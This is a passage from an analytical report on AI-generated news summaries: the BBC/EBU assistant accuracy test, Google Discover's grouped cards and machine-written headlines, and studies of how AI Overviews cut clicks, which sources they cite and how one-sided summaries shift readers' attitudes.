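The experiments described so far gave models a fixed set of articles. An AI assistant usually has to find its own sources, so it can leave out a dissenting account because it never retrieved it. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, reports one of the largest international tests of assistants on news. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, taken from real audiences, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They worked in 14 languages and collected the answers in May and June 2025.

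Journalists at the broadcasters rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, separation of opinion from fact, added editorial comment and context. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of answers and at least a minor one in 81 per cent. Significant problems were most common in sourcing, affecting 31 per cent of answers, followed by accuracy at 20 per cent and context at 14 per cent.

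| Assistant | Answers with any significant problem | Answers with a significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini raises the overall figure considerably. Without it, the average would be about 34 per cent. A sourcing problem could mean that the cited page didn't support a claim or that the answer had no sources, so an answer with a sourcing problem was not necessarily wrong.

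The context rating comes closest to measuring whether dissenting views were left out. Journalists judged whether an answer had enough information or relevant perspectives for a non-expert to understand the matter without being misled. In one case, Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Gemini relied on a satirical radio sketch and a Wikipedia page, presented the sketch as a serious source and linked to an unrelated video. The journalist who rated the answer said it had "zero context".

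The 14 per cent figure may underestimate how often assistants omit an important view. Journalists can mark a perspective as missing only if they know about it, and few people in Brussels or Vilnius would know what one city newspaper had reported about a tank. However, the rating also counts missing background, so some of the 14 per cent doesn't involve an omitted view.

Assistants had the most difficulty with disputed and fast-moving subjects. Excluding sourcing problems, 48 per cent of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant problem, as did 47 per cent of those about the death toll in the Myanmar earthquake. Only 9 per cent of answers about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup did. Assistants are therefore least reliable for readers who want a summary because a story is complicated.

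The test has some weaknesses. The broadcasters compete with AI assistants for audiences, so they have an interest in showing the assistants' faults. They also asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' own material where possible, which ordinary users seldom do and which may have caused some of the sourcing problems. They did not rate journalists' answers in the same way, so the results don't show how much worse the assistants were than a hurried human writer. But many of the faults, such as an altered quotation or a link to the wrong video, don't depend on the rater's sympathies.

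The assistants seem to have improved. In the BBC's first test, published in February 2025, 51 per cent of answers had a significant problem, compared with 37 per cent of the BBC's answers in the second. Refusals also fell, from 3 per cent to 0.5 per cent. When it released the second set of results, the EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026 it was still citing the 45 per cent figure, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). That figure describes free assistants from mid-2025. Their successors could be much better, or they could make fewer visible errors while leaving out just as much.

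## Google Discover's grouped stories and machine-written headlines

Google Discover is a personalised feed of articles and videos on the homepage of the Google app and to the left of the home screen on many Android phones. Unlike an AI assistant, it reaches people who haven't asked a question. PPC Land reported that in early February 2026, Discover supplied about 14.9 per cent of page views on the sites that Chartbeat measures worldwide, compared with 5.8 per cent from Google Search. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Traffic To News Publishers Drops From 51% To 27%* cites NewzDash figures showing that Discover's share of Google traffic to more than 400 news publishers rose from 37 per cent in 2023 to 67.5 per cent.

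An ordinary Discover card shows one article with its outlet's name, picture and headline. Since 2025, Google has been replacing some of these with cards that cover a group of articles and show text written by a language model.

### From summaries to headlines

Android Authority (2025) reported a test of the summaries on 15 July 2025 and noted that they could replace a publisher's name and logo. Google confirmed the same week that it was launching them in the United States, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Discover Officially Gets AI-Generated Summaries* (2025). Each summary was a few lines long and came with a notice that AI can make mistakes. By 21 August, Google was rolling them out widely in the stable version of its app.

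In early December, journalists noticed that software was writing headlines as well. Android Authority (2025) reported that Google called this a "small UI experiment". In January 2026, Google told The Verge that the headlines were now a feature because it "performs well for user satisfaction". 9to5Google's *Google Discover makes messy AI headlines a ‘feature’ because they ‘perform well’* reproduces the full statement. Satisfaction is a poor test of accuracy, though, because a reader who believes a false headline and scrolls on has no reason to be dissatisfied.

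Five examples show how the new headlines could differ from the articles beneath them. The first two come from The Decoder's *Google AI rewrites news headlines for its Discover feed*, the next two from 9to5Google and the last from CJR's *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (2026).

| What the article reported | Headline in Discover |
|---|---|
| Valve's new games machine resembles a console, "but don't expect it to be priced like one" (Ars Technica) | "Steam Machine price revealed" |
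| One AMD graphics card outsold a whole series of Nvidia cards at one German retailer | "AMD GPU tops Nvidia" |
| A faster type of wireless charger makes little difference, so buy the slower one (9to5Google) | "Qi2 slows older Pixels" |
| Amazon shipped a graphics card after the buyer had cancelled the order (Tom's Hardware) | "Free GPU & Amazon Scams" |
| The US had not reversed its ban on foreign drones (PCMag) | "US reverses foreign drone ban" |

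All five headlines are only four or five words long, which leaves little room for qualifications. Omitting "at one German retailer" made a curiosity look like a change in the market. The Steam Machine headline also leads readers to expect a price that the article doesn't give. The Decoder points out that this kind of clickbait goes against Google's own rules for Discover. In February 2026, Google updated the systems that choose articles for Discover, partly to reduce sensational content and clickbait (Google, 2026).

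These examples come from journalists who were looking for faults, often in headlines about their own work, so they don't show what share of Discover's headlines are wrong. 9to5Google considered one headline, for a PCMag article on faulty Google Home lights, a concise if slightly messy summary. But it also easily found several misleading ones, after Google had spent weeks refining the feature.

### Google's reply and the look of the cards

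Google said in its January statement that the headline belongs to an overview of a topic and reflects information from a range of sites, so it "is not a rewrite of an individual article headline".

If so, some of the mismatches may have begun with the grouping. 9to5Google found a card for an article about an Anker power bank whose headline described a different product. The Tom's Hardware article contained nothing about Amazon scams. In both cases, the wrong details could have come from another article in the group, since clustering software often groups articles on similar subjects as if they covered the same story. The drone headline is harder to defend this way, because whether the ban stood didn't depend on how many articles the software had combined.

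The reply also omits what readers saw. Android Authority's *Does this headline even matter?* (2026) describes the cards as they appeared in January. Each card showed up to three outlets' icons and a line such as "Android Authority +11" at the top, but lacked the Follow button that appears on a single outlet's card. The large picture came from the outlet named first. Tapping the picture opened that outlet's article, tapping the headline opened the machine-written summary, and tapping the line of names opened a list of all the articles with their original headlines. Readers saw the notice about AI only after pressing "See more". CJR adds that the cards often linked to just one story.

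Google may therefore be right about how its software produced the headlines, but the design still made it easy for readers to attribute them to someone else. A person who saw PCMag's name and picture next to "US reverses foreign drone ban" would reasonably have blamed PCMag. Google could have prevented much of this confusion by putting the notice beside the headline.

Google has also tried rewriting individual headlines in Search. In March 2026 The Verge found that Search had rewritten a headline about Microsoft giving Copilot a new brand "in the most Microsoft way possible". The new version was "Copilot Changes: Marketing Teams at it Again". Google told CJR that this was a small experiment, that the new words came from the article's page, and that it had no plans to roll the feature out.

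Apple had a more acute version of the same problem. Its iPhone software condensed several alerts from one app into a single notification under that app's name. In December 2024, users received a false notification under the BBC's name that Luigi Mangione, accused of murdering an American insurance executive, had shot himself. The BBC complained, and Apple suspended the summaries for news apps in January 2025. It brought them back in September 2025 with iOS 26 as an opt-in feature, with a warning that a summary may change a headline's meaning.

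The two companies may have responded differently partly because of who could complain. The BBC could point to a false statement that appeared under its name alone. A false headline on a card that names one outlet "+11" damages twelve publishers a little, and none of them can easily show readers that it didn't write the headline.

### Fourteen outlets on one card

The grouped cards reached Britain in June 2026. Tobitt (2026), in *Google AI changes could deal further blow to publisher Discover traffic*, describes one that Nicola Agius found. Agius is in charge of search and Discover strategy at Reach, which owns the Mirror. The card, about Jennifer Lopez's appearance at an Ariana Grande concert, had a link to People magazine, a short machine-written summary and small icons showing that Google had grouped 14 publishers.

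The articles covered different stories. One was about Lopez's outfit, another about a dig at Ben Affleck and another about her relationship with her daughter. According to Agius, the summary wasn't relevant to all of them.

The software had grouped these articles correctly by the usual test, since all of them were about the same event, but they covered it from different angles and weren't interchangeable. A card filled from each sub-cluster in turn, as in Google's patent, could have shown three headlines, one for each angle, and let readers choose. A single summary has to either cover one angle or be vague enough to cover them all.

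Agius could open only the People article and said she would happily have read more than one. Google later told Press Gazette that all the links worked and that users could tap the cluster of related stories at the bottom of the card to see the full list. But if someone who studies Discover for a living missed the list, many casual readers will miss it too. Lily Ray of the marketing agency Amsive described another obstacle: tapping a publisher's icon often leads to its YouTube account instead of its article.

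Grouped cards could increase or reduce the diversity of outlets readers see. An ordinary card offers one outlet, while this one put 14 within a couple of taps. A reader who opened the list and read three articles would have seen more outlets and angles than an ordinary card could provide. A reader who tapped the picture would have read the article from *People*, much as with an ordinary card. A reader who stopped at the summary would have opened no articles, though the row of logos suggested wide coverage.

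Damien Andell, who follows Google Discover closely, posted on 23 October 2026 that tapping the sources at the bottom of a summary card no longer opened the small feed of articles behind it. Schwartz (2026) relayed the post in *Google Discover Testing Disabling Clicks In Sources Section* but could not reproduce the problem, so it probably affected only some people. Within days Rajan Patel, a senior figure at Google Search, said that a bug in an experiment had caused the problem and that Google had switched the experiment off, according to Position Zéro's *Google Discover : l’accès aux sources rétabli après un bug 2* (2026).

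The bug affected the same feature Google had mentioned in its reply about the Lopez card, but it can't explain what Agius saw four months earlier. Andell also found the name of the setting involved, "disable_aio_sources_button_tap", which suggests somebody had built a switch for this purpose. Google's account could still be true if a fault turned the switch on for people who weren't supposed to be in the test.

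Google has openly tested another way to keep readers on its own pages. In September, *Google Discover now wants you to read and see less* (Sharma, 2026) described a "Dive deeper" button that opens a machine-written overview instead of the publisher's article or video. The overview can include links to the original reporting, related stories and people's reactions, so a curious reader may find more there than in one article, but the reader sees Google's account first.

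### What the click data can show

Publishers had no official figures on these cards' clicks until December 2026, when Google added them to Search Console, its free tool for site owners. Google provides separate reports for AI features in Search and in Discover. It also announced that half of the sites that appear daily in its Search AI features have a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. The click-through rate is the share of a link's appearances that lead to a click. The claim is less impressive than it sounds, because the other half must have the same rate or a lower one.

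In *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, Wilson-Beales (2026) found that most of the websites he checked did worse in the AI features than in Search overall. Between the two periods he compared, impressions in Search's AI features rose on every site, while click-through rates fell on most. The gap was much wider in Discover. On most of the publishers' sites, AI features accounted for a large share of visibility but a much smaller share of clicks. Wilson-Beales, who advises publishers, says his sites aren't a fair sample of the web and that Google may be right about the rest.

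Even perfect data of this kind could not show how many visits publishers lose because of the summaries. Suppose a newspaper's ordinary Discover cards get 600,000 impressions and 27,000 clicks, a rate of 4.5 per cent, while its grouped cards get 400,000 impressions and 3,000 clicks, or 0.75 per cent. If the grouped stories would have drawn clicks at the ordinary rate without the summaries, they would have brought 18,000 visits, so the newspaper has lost 15,000. If few people would have opened those stories anyway, it may have lost none. Wilson-Beales mentions both possibilities and says the report doesn't show which is right.

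Grouping may also lower click-through rates by adding impressions. If Google records an impression for every outlet on a card that lists 14, and every reader opens exactly one article, the outlets' average click-through rate is only 7 per cent, even though every reader goes beyond the summary. Most of the 14 would probably not have appeared in a given reader's feed without the group, so they lose no clicks from the extra impressions.

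### Falling traffic and its possible causes

Publishers' total traffic from Google has fallen. Chartbeat's *Pageviews are down, but AI’s impact is complicated* reports that page views from Google Search fell by 34 per cent between December 2024 and December 2025, and those from Discover by 16 per cent. Tobitt (2026), in *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025*, gives Chartbeat figures for more than 2,500 publishers' sites in the year to November, when Search traffic fell by 33 per cent and Discover traffic by 21 per cent. The Search estimates almost agree, but the Discover estimates differ by five points, which suggests that Discover traffic varies a good deal from month to month or between sets of sites.

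*Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* (Southern, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the decline in Search traffic had steepened to 40 per cent a year and Discover's decline had also worsened. *Search drops to 12% of North American publisher pageviews, Chartbeat finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that search supplied 12 per cent of North American publishers' page views in the third quarter, down from 21 per cent a year earlier. Search's share fell in nine of Chartbeat's ten regions and rose only in Africa. These shares may include Discover, since Chartbeat's earlier report treats it as part of search.

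Discover's machine-written headlines were still a test in December 2025, so they can hardly have caused the fall over the preceding year. The summaries are a more plausible cause, since Chartbeat's *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (2026) places most of the decline after mid-2025, about when they launched. But the summaries began in the United States, while the figures are global, and Google was making other changes at the same time.

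One of those changes was in the feed's contents. By June 2026, social media posts made up almost a quarter of Discover, according to NewzDash figures that Agius cited. The number of publishers appearing there had also grown by about 64 per cent in a year, and they included more regional, very local and niche outlets. An established publisher could lose visits to these newcomers even if nobody read a summary. Readers may also have gained a wider choice of outlets, although a count of publishers doesn't show how many people opened their articles.

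Individual publishers' results also point to more than one cause. Reach reported in July 2026 that referrals from Google had fallen by 55 per cent in a year, according to PPC Land (2026). The Times's traffic from Discover was up by more than a third in May. Anna Sbuttoni, the newspaper's deputy head of digital, said the stories that did well there were increasingly original reporting and hard news, whereas a year earlier they had been quirky stories about things like shark bites. Google had said its February update would favour original reporting and hard news. To isolate the effect of the summaries, Google or an independent researcher would have to remove them for a random group of users, as researchers have done with AI Overviews in Search.

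Publishers' overall traffic has fallen much less than their traffic from Google. Average weekly page views across Chartbeat's network fell 6 per cent, from 7.64 billion in 2024, a year full of elections, to 7.19 billion in 2025. *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) charts Similarweb data in which visits to top American news sites fell 30 per cent between November 2024 and August 2026, from about 68 million to 47.6 million. That probably exaggerates the trend, because the chart starts in the month of a presidential election.

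Chartbeat calls the change a redistribution because visits from another page of the same site grew from about 38 to 41 per cent of page views. The term is a little generous, since both shares equal about 2.9 billion page views in an average week. Loyal readers seem to have kept reading as much as before without making up for the lost visits.

This could narrow people's choice of outlets even if they read nearly as much news, given how few outlets Ofcom's homepage readers used. Small sites are also losing the most search traffic. Chartbeat found that it fell by 60 per cent at sites with 1,000 to 10,000 daily page views, 47 per cent at medium-sized sites and 22 per cent at the largest. Chartbeat labels these as changes over one year, while Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) describes them as changes over two. Chatbots supply less than 1 per cent of page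 views, so they replace few of the lost visits.

### Opting out and signing up

Publishers can use Search Console to keep their articles out of Google's AI features. The new reports show how many clicks they would put at risk by doing so, but Wilson-Beales notes that they would lose fewer than that, because some readers would arrive through ordinary links instead. A publisher that leaves a group of 14 can't stop Google from summarising the other 13, and if its article had the only dissenting detail, the summary would no longer include it.

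In December 2025 Google announced a separate commercial pilot for publishers that want to take part, starting with a small number that included The Guardian, Der Spiegel and The Washington Post. The plans included machine-written overviews of articles on the participating publications' Google News pages, and audio briefings. On 15 October 2026 Google said the programme had grown to more than 400 publications (*400 publications are now partnering with us on our News AI pilot*, 2026).

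An overview on a publication's own page avoids some of the problems with Discover's grouped cards, because editors can compare it with the article it describes and readers know whose reporting they are getting. But it covers only one outlet's account, so readers who want to compare accounts of an event still have to visit several pages.

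## How Google's AI Overviews change clicks and opinions

The best evidence on whether machine-written answers keep people from opening articles comes from Google Search, where researchers randomly removed AI Overviews from some people's results. Other researchers have recorded how often overviews appear, which pages they cite and whether those pages support them. An experiment has also tested whether a summary changes what people think about a disputed subject.

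### Hiding the overviews

For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer. Each installed a browser extension that recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks in January and February 2026. The extension left the results page unchanged for 396 people. For another 374, it removed any AI Overview as the page loaded and moved the remaining results up to fill the gap. It sent the other 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational search tool, whenever they searched.

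More than 95 per cent of the people in the first two groups either noticed no change or weren't sure if there had been one, so knowing what the researchers were testing is unlikely to have affected their behaviour.

The main measure was organic clicks, meaning clicks on unpaid links to outside websites. These are the results for the first two groups:

| | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
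| Organic clicks per search, where Google had an overview to show | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Zero-click searches, where Google had an overview to show | 72% | 54% |
| Organic clicks per search, other searches | 0.63 | 0.66 (not significant) |
| Zero-click searches, other searches | 50% | 47% (not significant) |

Hiding the overviews raised clicks by about 61 per cent, which means that showing them cut clicks by 38 per cent. The last two rows are a check on the method, because they cover pages where the extension changed nothing. The two groups behaved much alike on those pages.

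These figures come from the April 2026 draft. A June revision put the loss of clicks at 39.8 per cent and the rise in zero-click searches at 34.5 per cent, according to the abstract of Agarwal's seminar talk *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (2026). Sen explained in Seufert's podcast *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks* that the researchers swapped the first two groups after the two weeks and got consistent results. Liu (2026) reports in *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* that a second randomised experiment, by Wang and colleagues, also found a loss of about 40 per cent of clicks.

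The 38 per cent applies only to searches with an overview, which were 42 per cent of the total. Across all searches, people made 19 per cent fewer organic clicks with overviews than without them (0.52 per search against 0.64). Chartbeat measured a much larger fall, of about a third, in publishers' search traffic during 2025, so overviews probably explain only part of it, unless they reduce clicks to news sites more than to other sites.

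### Position, engagement and satisfaction

More than 80 per cent of the overviews appeared at the top of the page, and these account for almost all of the drop in clicks. On those searches, people made an average of 0.32 clicks with the overview and 0.60 without it. On searches where the overview was further down, the averages were 0.68 and 0.69.

This suggests that publishers might lose far fewer visits if Google moved overviews down the page. But Google chose the positions, and it may have put overviews lower on searches where people already wanted to visit a website. Only an experiment that showed the same overview in different positions could separate the two explanations.

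The first ordinary result received 0.12 clicks per search when the overview appeared at the top and 0.23 when the extension hid it. Hiding the overview also roughly doubled clicks in most lower positions, but those results gained fewer clicks because they had few to begin with. The top-ranked site therefore loses the most visits to overviews, though overviews don't seem to make the remaining clicks much more concentrated.

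Google has argued that the clicks people still make are higher quality. According to PPC Land, the June revision tested this with three measures: how often people used the back button to return to the results, how often they left within ten seconds without doing anything else, and how long they stayed. None differed meaningfully between the groups. If overviews had mostly removed careless clicks, the remaining visits should have been longer and more engaged than those in the other group.

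The survey at the end found no benefit to users either. On a five-point scale, people rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it at about 4, with or without overviews. Agarwal cautioned in the podcast that people answered after two weeks, so someone who had saved a few seconds on some searches might not remember it.

The survey could at least detect a large difference, since people in the AI Mode group rated their satisfaction more than a point lower, at 2.9. They also made only 0.36 organic clicks per search. But many of them removed the extension or found a way around it, so those who remained were not a random group. Agarwal and Sen therefore treat the results as exploratory.

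### What the experiment leaves open about news

Agarwal and Sen counted visits to all outside websites together and gave no separate result for news sites. Sen said in the podcast that a sample of about a thousand people was too small to study subgroups well.

The loss of clicks was clear for informational searches, in which people want an answer, and which made up 71 per cent of the total. The researchers found no significant effect for navigational searches, in which people want a particular site, though that estimate was imprecise. These results are only a rough guide, but they suggest that someone who types "election results" is more likely to stop at an overview than someone who types "bbc news". An outlet with loyal readers may therefore lose less than one that depends on people searching for a subject.

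News sites may also lose less traffic than other sites. In a 2025 survey of members of the trade group Digital Content Next, traffic from Google was down about 7 per cent at news publishers and 14 per cent at others (The Desk, 2025). But the survey covered only 19 companies over eight weeks, and it didn't isolate the effect of overviews.

### Browsing records from 900 Americans

In the observational study *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center examined the browsing records of 900 US adults from March 2025, when overviews appeared on about 18 per cent of searches. People clicked a search result on 8 per cent of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the overview on only 1 per cent of visits to pages with one. They ended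 their browsing session after 26 per cent of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 16 per cent of visits to pages without one.

Unlike the experiment's paid volunteers, the panel was designed to represent the country. But Google decides which searches get an overview, and it may choose those that people would have ended without a click anyway. Suppose half of all searches are for simple facts, such as the height of a mountain, and lead to a click 8 per cent of the time with or without an overview. The other half lead to a click 15 per cent of the time. If Google puts overviews only on the simple searches, the records will show the same gap that Chapekis and colleagues found, even though the overviews have no effect.

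The gap remained after the researchers accounted for the length and wording of each search and for each person's habits. But they warn that their data cannot show cause, because two searches with the same length and grammar can have different purposes.

In the experiment, comparing searches that showed an overview with those that didn't would have given an estimate close to the true effect. When overviews were hidden, searches that would have had one drew 0.61 clicks on average and the rest drew 0.66, so the two kinds of search were not very different to begin with. A researcher who had only the unaltered group's records would have compared 0.38 with 0.63 and estimated a loss of 40 per cent.

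News could be an exception. *Surviving the clickpocalypse*, an analysis by Scrunch, which sells AI-search tools, reports that about 20 per cent of news searches with an overview led to a publisher's site, compared with 30 per cent of those without. It attributes most of the gap to the kinds of news search that get overviews. The estimate comes from observational data, but if it is right, overviews reduce news clicks by much less than 40 per cent.

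The records also missed some clicks. The researchers collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April, up to six weeks after people had seen them, and counted a click only when the next page a person visited matched a link on the collected page. If a news result had dropped off by then, a click on it counted as leaving Google for an unrelated site. The click rates of 8 and 15 per cent are therefore probably too low. Some searches also may not have had the same overview in March as in April.

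### Why the share of searches with an overview varies

Estimates of how often overviews appear range from about one in seven searches to nearly all. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) report the lowest recent figure, 13.7 per cent of 55,393 trending searches sent to Google from a browser with no history between 13 March and 21 April 2026. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, found 67 per cent with a fixed list of queries, and *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) found 97 per cent with another list in English.

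| Study | Searches | Share with an overview |
|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | People's own searches, March 2025 | 18% |
| Agarwal and Sen | People's own searches, January and February 2026 | 42% |
| Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery | Trending searches, March and April 2026 | 13.7% |
| Aral and colleagues | A fixed list, 2024 and 2025 | 67% |
| *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* | A fixed list in English | 97% |

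The experiment's 42 per cent is based on whatever people searched for over two weeks, including health, shopping and work. It is close to Similarweb's estimate, cited by Liu, that overviews appeared on 43 per cent of US searches by mid-2026, up from 15 per cent a year earlier. The gap between the panel's 18 per cent and the experiment's 42 per cent is therefore mostly due to overviews becoming more common.

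Trending searches differ from ordinary ones. Half of those in the audit were about sport, and many were just a name. Two-word searches made up 41 per cent of the sample, and only 3.4 per cent of them returned an overview. Questions returned one 64.7 per cent of the time and other searches 9.5 per cent, but fewer than 8 per cent of the trending searches were questions.

Whether people phrase a search as a question can't explain the whole difference. At the audit's rates, they would have to phrase nearly 60 per cent of their searches as questions to reach an overall rate of 42 per cent. Subject and freshness must matter too. Google says it holds overviews back on sensitive and rapidly evolving topics, and news is often both. Only 7.5 per cent of trending searches about politics and 9.6 per cent of those about law and government had an overview.

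Google does show AI Overviews for some big news, though. On 2 April, when the Artemis II mission launched, 32 per cent of the day's trending searches returned an overview. The rate for health was 26.6 per cent, even though health is about as sensitive as politics. Google does not publish its criteria, so a reader can't know why one story has an overview and another doesn't.

### Which sources the overviews cite

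The typical overview in the audit cited eight pages. On average, 29.8 per cent of the domains an overview cited were not on the first page of ordinary results for the same search. Citations were also spread more widely across sites than ordinary results were. The ten most-cited sites supplied 29.7 per cent of the overviews' references, while the ten most common sites in first-page results supplied 54.5 per cent of the links there. Much of that difference is due to social media and video platforms, which supplied half of the first-page links but only 14 per cent of the overviews' references.

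Overviews name sources that the ordinary results leave out, which nominally increases outlet diversity, but few people open the original articles. Links in the overviews supplied about 8 per cent of clicks in the experiment, according to Agarwal and Sen, and people in the 2025 panel clicked them on 1 per cent of visits. The sources may still influence the answer that readers see.

The sites cited in AI Overviews were more credible on average than those linked on the first page of results, scoring 0.73 compared with 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines several ratings of news sites. But people mostly click near the top, and the first three ordinary results scored slightly higher than the overviews' sources, at 0.75 compared with 0.74. Someone who would have opened one of those three links therefore doesn't get more credible sources from the overview.

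Aral and colleagues found that AI search cited fewer highly credible sources and more that were not credible than traditional search did. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery still found an advantage for overviews when they tried ratings from the same organisation, Media Bias/Fact Check, so the broad categories in Aral and colleagues' scale probably don't explain the disagreement. The different searches and dates are a more likely explanation. Aral and colleagues also found that AI answers varied less than traditional results in every category of information, so an answer can draw on many sites and still give readers fewer accounts.

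### Claims that the cited pages don't support

To check accuracy, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery used a language model to break the overviews into 98,020 individual claims and compare each with the full text of the cited pages. The model classified 11 per cent of the claims as unsupported.

| Judgement | Share of claims | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted | 7.0% | None of the cited pages addresses the claim |
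| Incorrect | 2.7% | A cited page contradicts the claim |
| Ambiguous | 1.4% | The cited pages conflict with each other |

"Omitted" means that a claim in the overview is missing from the pages the overview cites. For example, one overview said that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on a site called AXS, but none of the cited pages mentioned AXS. The claim might be true, but a reader couldn't confirm it from those pages.

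The audit therefore didn't measure the loss of dissenting detail. An overview of the chemical plant explosion could get a perfect score with ten supported sentences and no mention of the inspector. The "ambiguous" label comes a little closer to measuring that loss, because it marks claims on which the sources disagree. But it applies only to claims the overview includes, and the researchers' example is trivial, a film that one source dates to 2023 and another to 2024.

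An overview contained about 13 claims on average, so even a modest share of unsupported claims affects many overviews. Only 42 per cent of the overviews had support for every claim. About 94 per cent of claims about politics were supported, which was better than average.

The true failure rate is probably below 11 per cent. The researchers didn't collect text from social media or video sites, and if those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5 per cent. Weather forecasts and school closures also changed between the overview and the check, so a correct temperature could count as an error. The model's checks seem sound, since people who reviewed 100 of its judgements agreed with 98.

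### A one-sided summary above balanced results

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested whether a summary can change opinions when the rest of the page is balanced. They showed 2,004 US adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had twelve results in random order: four on benefits, four on harms and four neutral. Most participants also saw a summary of about 100 words at the top or in the middle of the page. A language model had written it from the same results, with instructions to mention only the benefits or only the harms.

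Participants then answered questions on six-point scales. The table gives the average shift towards the summary's position, compared with people who saw no summary. The figure in brackets is Cohen's d, which is the shift divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary).

| | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the product or practice | 0.38 (0.25) | 0.40 (0.27) |
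| Intention to use it | 0.15 (0.09, not significant) | 0.35 (0.21) |
| Views on restricting it | 0.06 (0.04, not significant) | 0.34 (0.23) |

An effect of 0.25 is usually called small, and means that a typical person who read the summary of benefits had a more favourable attitude than about 60 per cent of those who read no summary, compared with 50 per cent if the summary had no effect. But a single reading produced this shift, even though the summary added no information to the page and four of the results made the opposite case. A summary can therefore shift readers' attitudes towards one side even when the page still shows a range of viewpoints.

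The summary's position mattered less than its presence. Moving it from the middle of the page to the top strengthened the effect on attitudes by 0.10 standard deviations for benefits, which was not significant, and by 0.17 for harms. It made no significant difference to intentions or policy views. In the click experiment, by contrast, overviews lower on the page had no measurable effect. People in the attitude experiment had been told to look over a short page, so they were likely to notice a summary in the middle, whereas someone in a hurry may never scroll that far.

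These results are limited evidence about news. The participants hadn't chosen to search for anything, they couldn't open the results, and the websites were invented, so nobody could look for a trusted newspaper. The researchers also deliberately made every summary one-sided. Real overviews may present both sides, and they appear on few political searches. Many people would also be harder to persuade about politics than about sweeteners, because they have settled political loyalties.

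The effect on news could also be larger in some cases. Summaries of benefits were more persuasive among people who knew little about the issue, as nearly everyone does on the first day of a news story. Both kinds of summary had more influence on some outcomes among people who trusted AI. An experiment on news would need real articles about a current event, summaries like those Google shows, and a second survey some weeks later to see whether any change in opinion lasts.

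### Google's position on traffic

Google disputes that overviews have greatly reduced traffic to websites. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, wrote in 2025 that outside studies "inaccurately suggest dramatic declines in aggregate traffic", as Digiday reported. Google also said that Pew used a flawed method and a skewed set of searches.

Google's strongest argument is that fewer clicks per search needn't reduce total traffic if overviews lead people to search more often. Agarwal and Sen tested this too. People who saw overviews made about 98 searches in two weeks, and those who didn't made about 93, a difference well within the range of chance. On searches where Google had an overview to show, people made about 16 clicks each in total with overviews visible and 7.6 more with them hidden, so any extra searching did not make up for the lost clicks.

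Two weeks is too short to rule out slower changes, such as people gradually bringing more of their questions to Google. Google could test this by hiding overviews from a random group of users for a year. It has the data to answer the question, but in its public statements it relies on totals that outsiders can't check.

### Why publishers stay in

Until 2026, a publisher could keep its articles out of AI Overviews only by leaving Google's search results altogether or by giving up the lines of text that appear under its links. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) cites a 2019 Google experiment in which a display similar to links without that text cut traffic to news publishers by 45 per cent. Publishers could also refuse to let Google train its Gemini models on their articles. This didn't affect how the articles appeared in search, but it didn't keep them out of AI Overviews either.

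On 3 June 2026 the CMA ordered Google to let publishers opt out of its AI search features and to credit their content more clearly, as Southern (2026) reports in *Google Must Let Websites Opt Out Of AI Search Features In UK*. Google opened an opt-out setting to some UK sites on 17 June and to all sites worldwide on 31 August. The setting removes a site from AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Discover together, and Google says using it doesn't affect a site's ordinary ranking.

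Almost no sites seem to have used the opt-out setting. Only a site's owner can see the setting, so Liu looked for sites that still ranked well but no longer appeared among the overviews' sources. The search focused on about 22,000 sites that already blocked AI companies' crawlers, since their owners had most clearly refused AI. After a week, more than 99.5 per cent of those with enough data were still being cited. By mid-November the share of sites without citations had not risen, and publishers and news sites showed no sign of withdrawing. The method could miss a site that excluded only one section or left for a few weeks, but it would have detected a large withdrawal.

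The experiment suggests why. Suppose a newspaper is the first ordinary result for 1,000 searches that show an overview at the top. At the rates Agarwal and Sen measured, it gets about 120 visits from that result, compared with about 230 without the overview. If the newspaper opted out, Google could still write the summary from other sources, as with Discover's grouped cards. The newspaper would still get about 120 visits from the ordinary result but would lose any that came from its citation in the overview. All the publishers that cover a subject would have to opt out together to recover the other 110.

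The CMA suggests that the right to opt out strengthens publishers' position in negotiations, according to MediaPost's *Google Gives U.K. Publishers A Way To Opt Out* (2026). This is most plausible for an outlet that Google can't easily replace, such as one with an exclusive story, though rivals often rewrite exclusives within hours. Tim Cowen, a competition lawyer and co-founder of the campaign group Movement for an Open Web, is quoted in Stronach's *Study: Google AI Overviews slash clicks by 40%* objecting that the rules contain no mechanism for payment. The CMA also requires Google to offer control over individual pages by March 2027, which would let a newspaper withhold its investigations but still include its weather reports.

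### Competition cases in Europe and the United States

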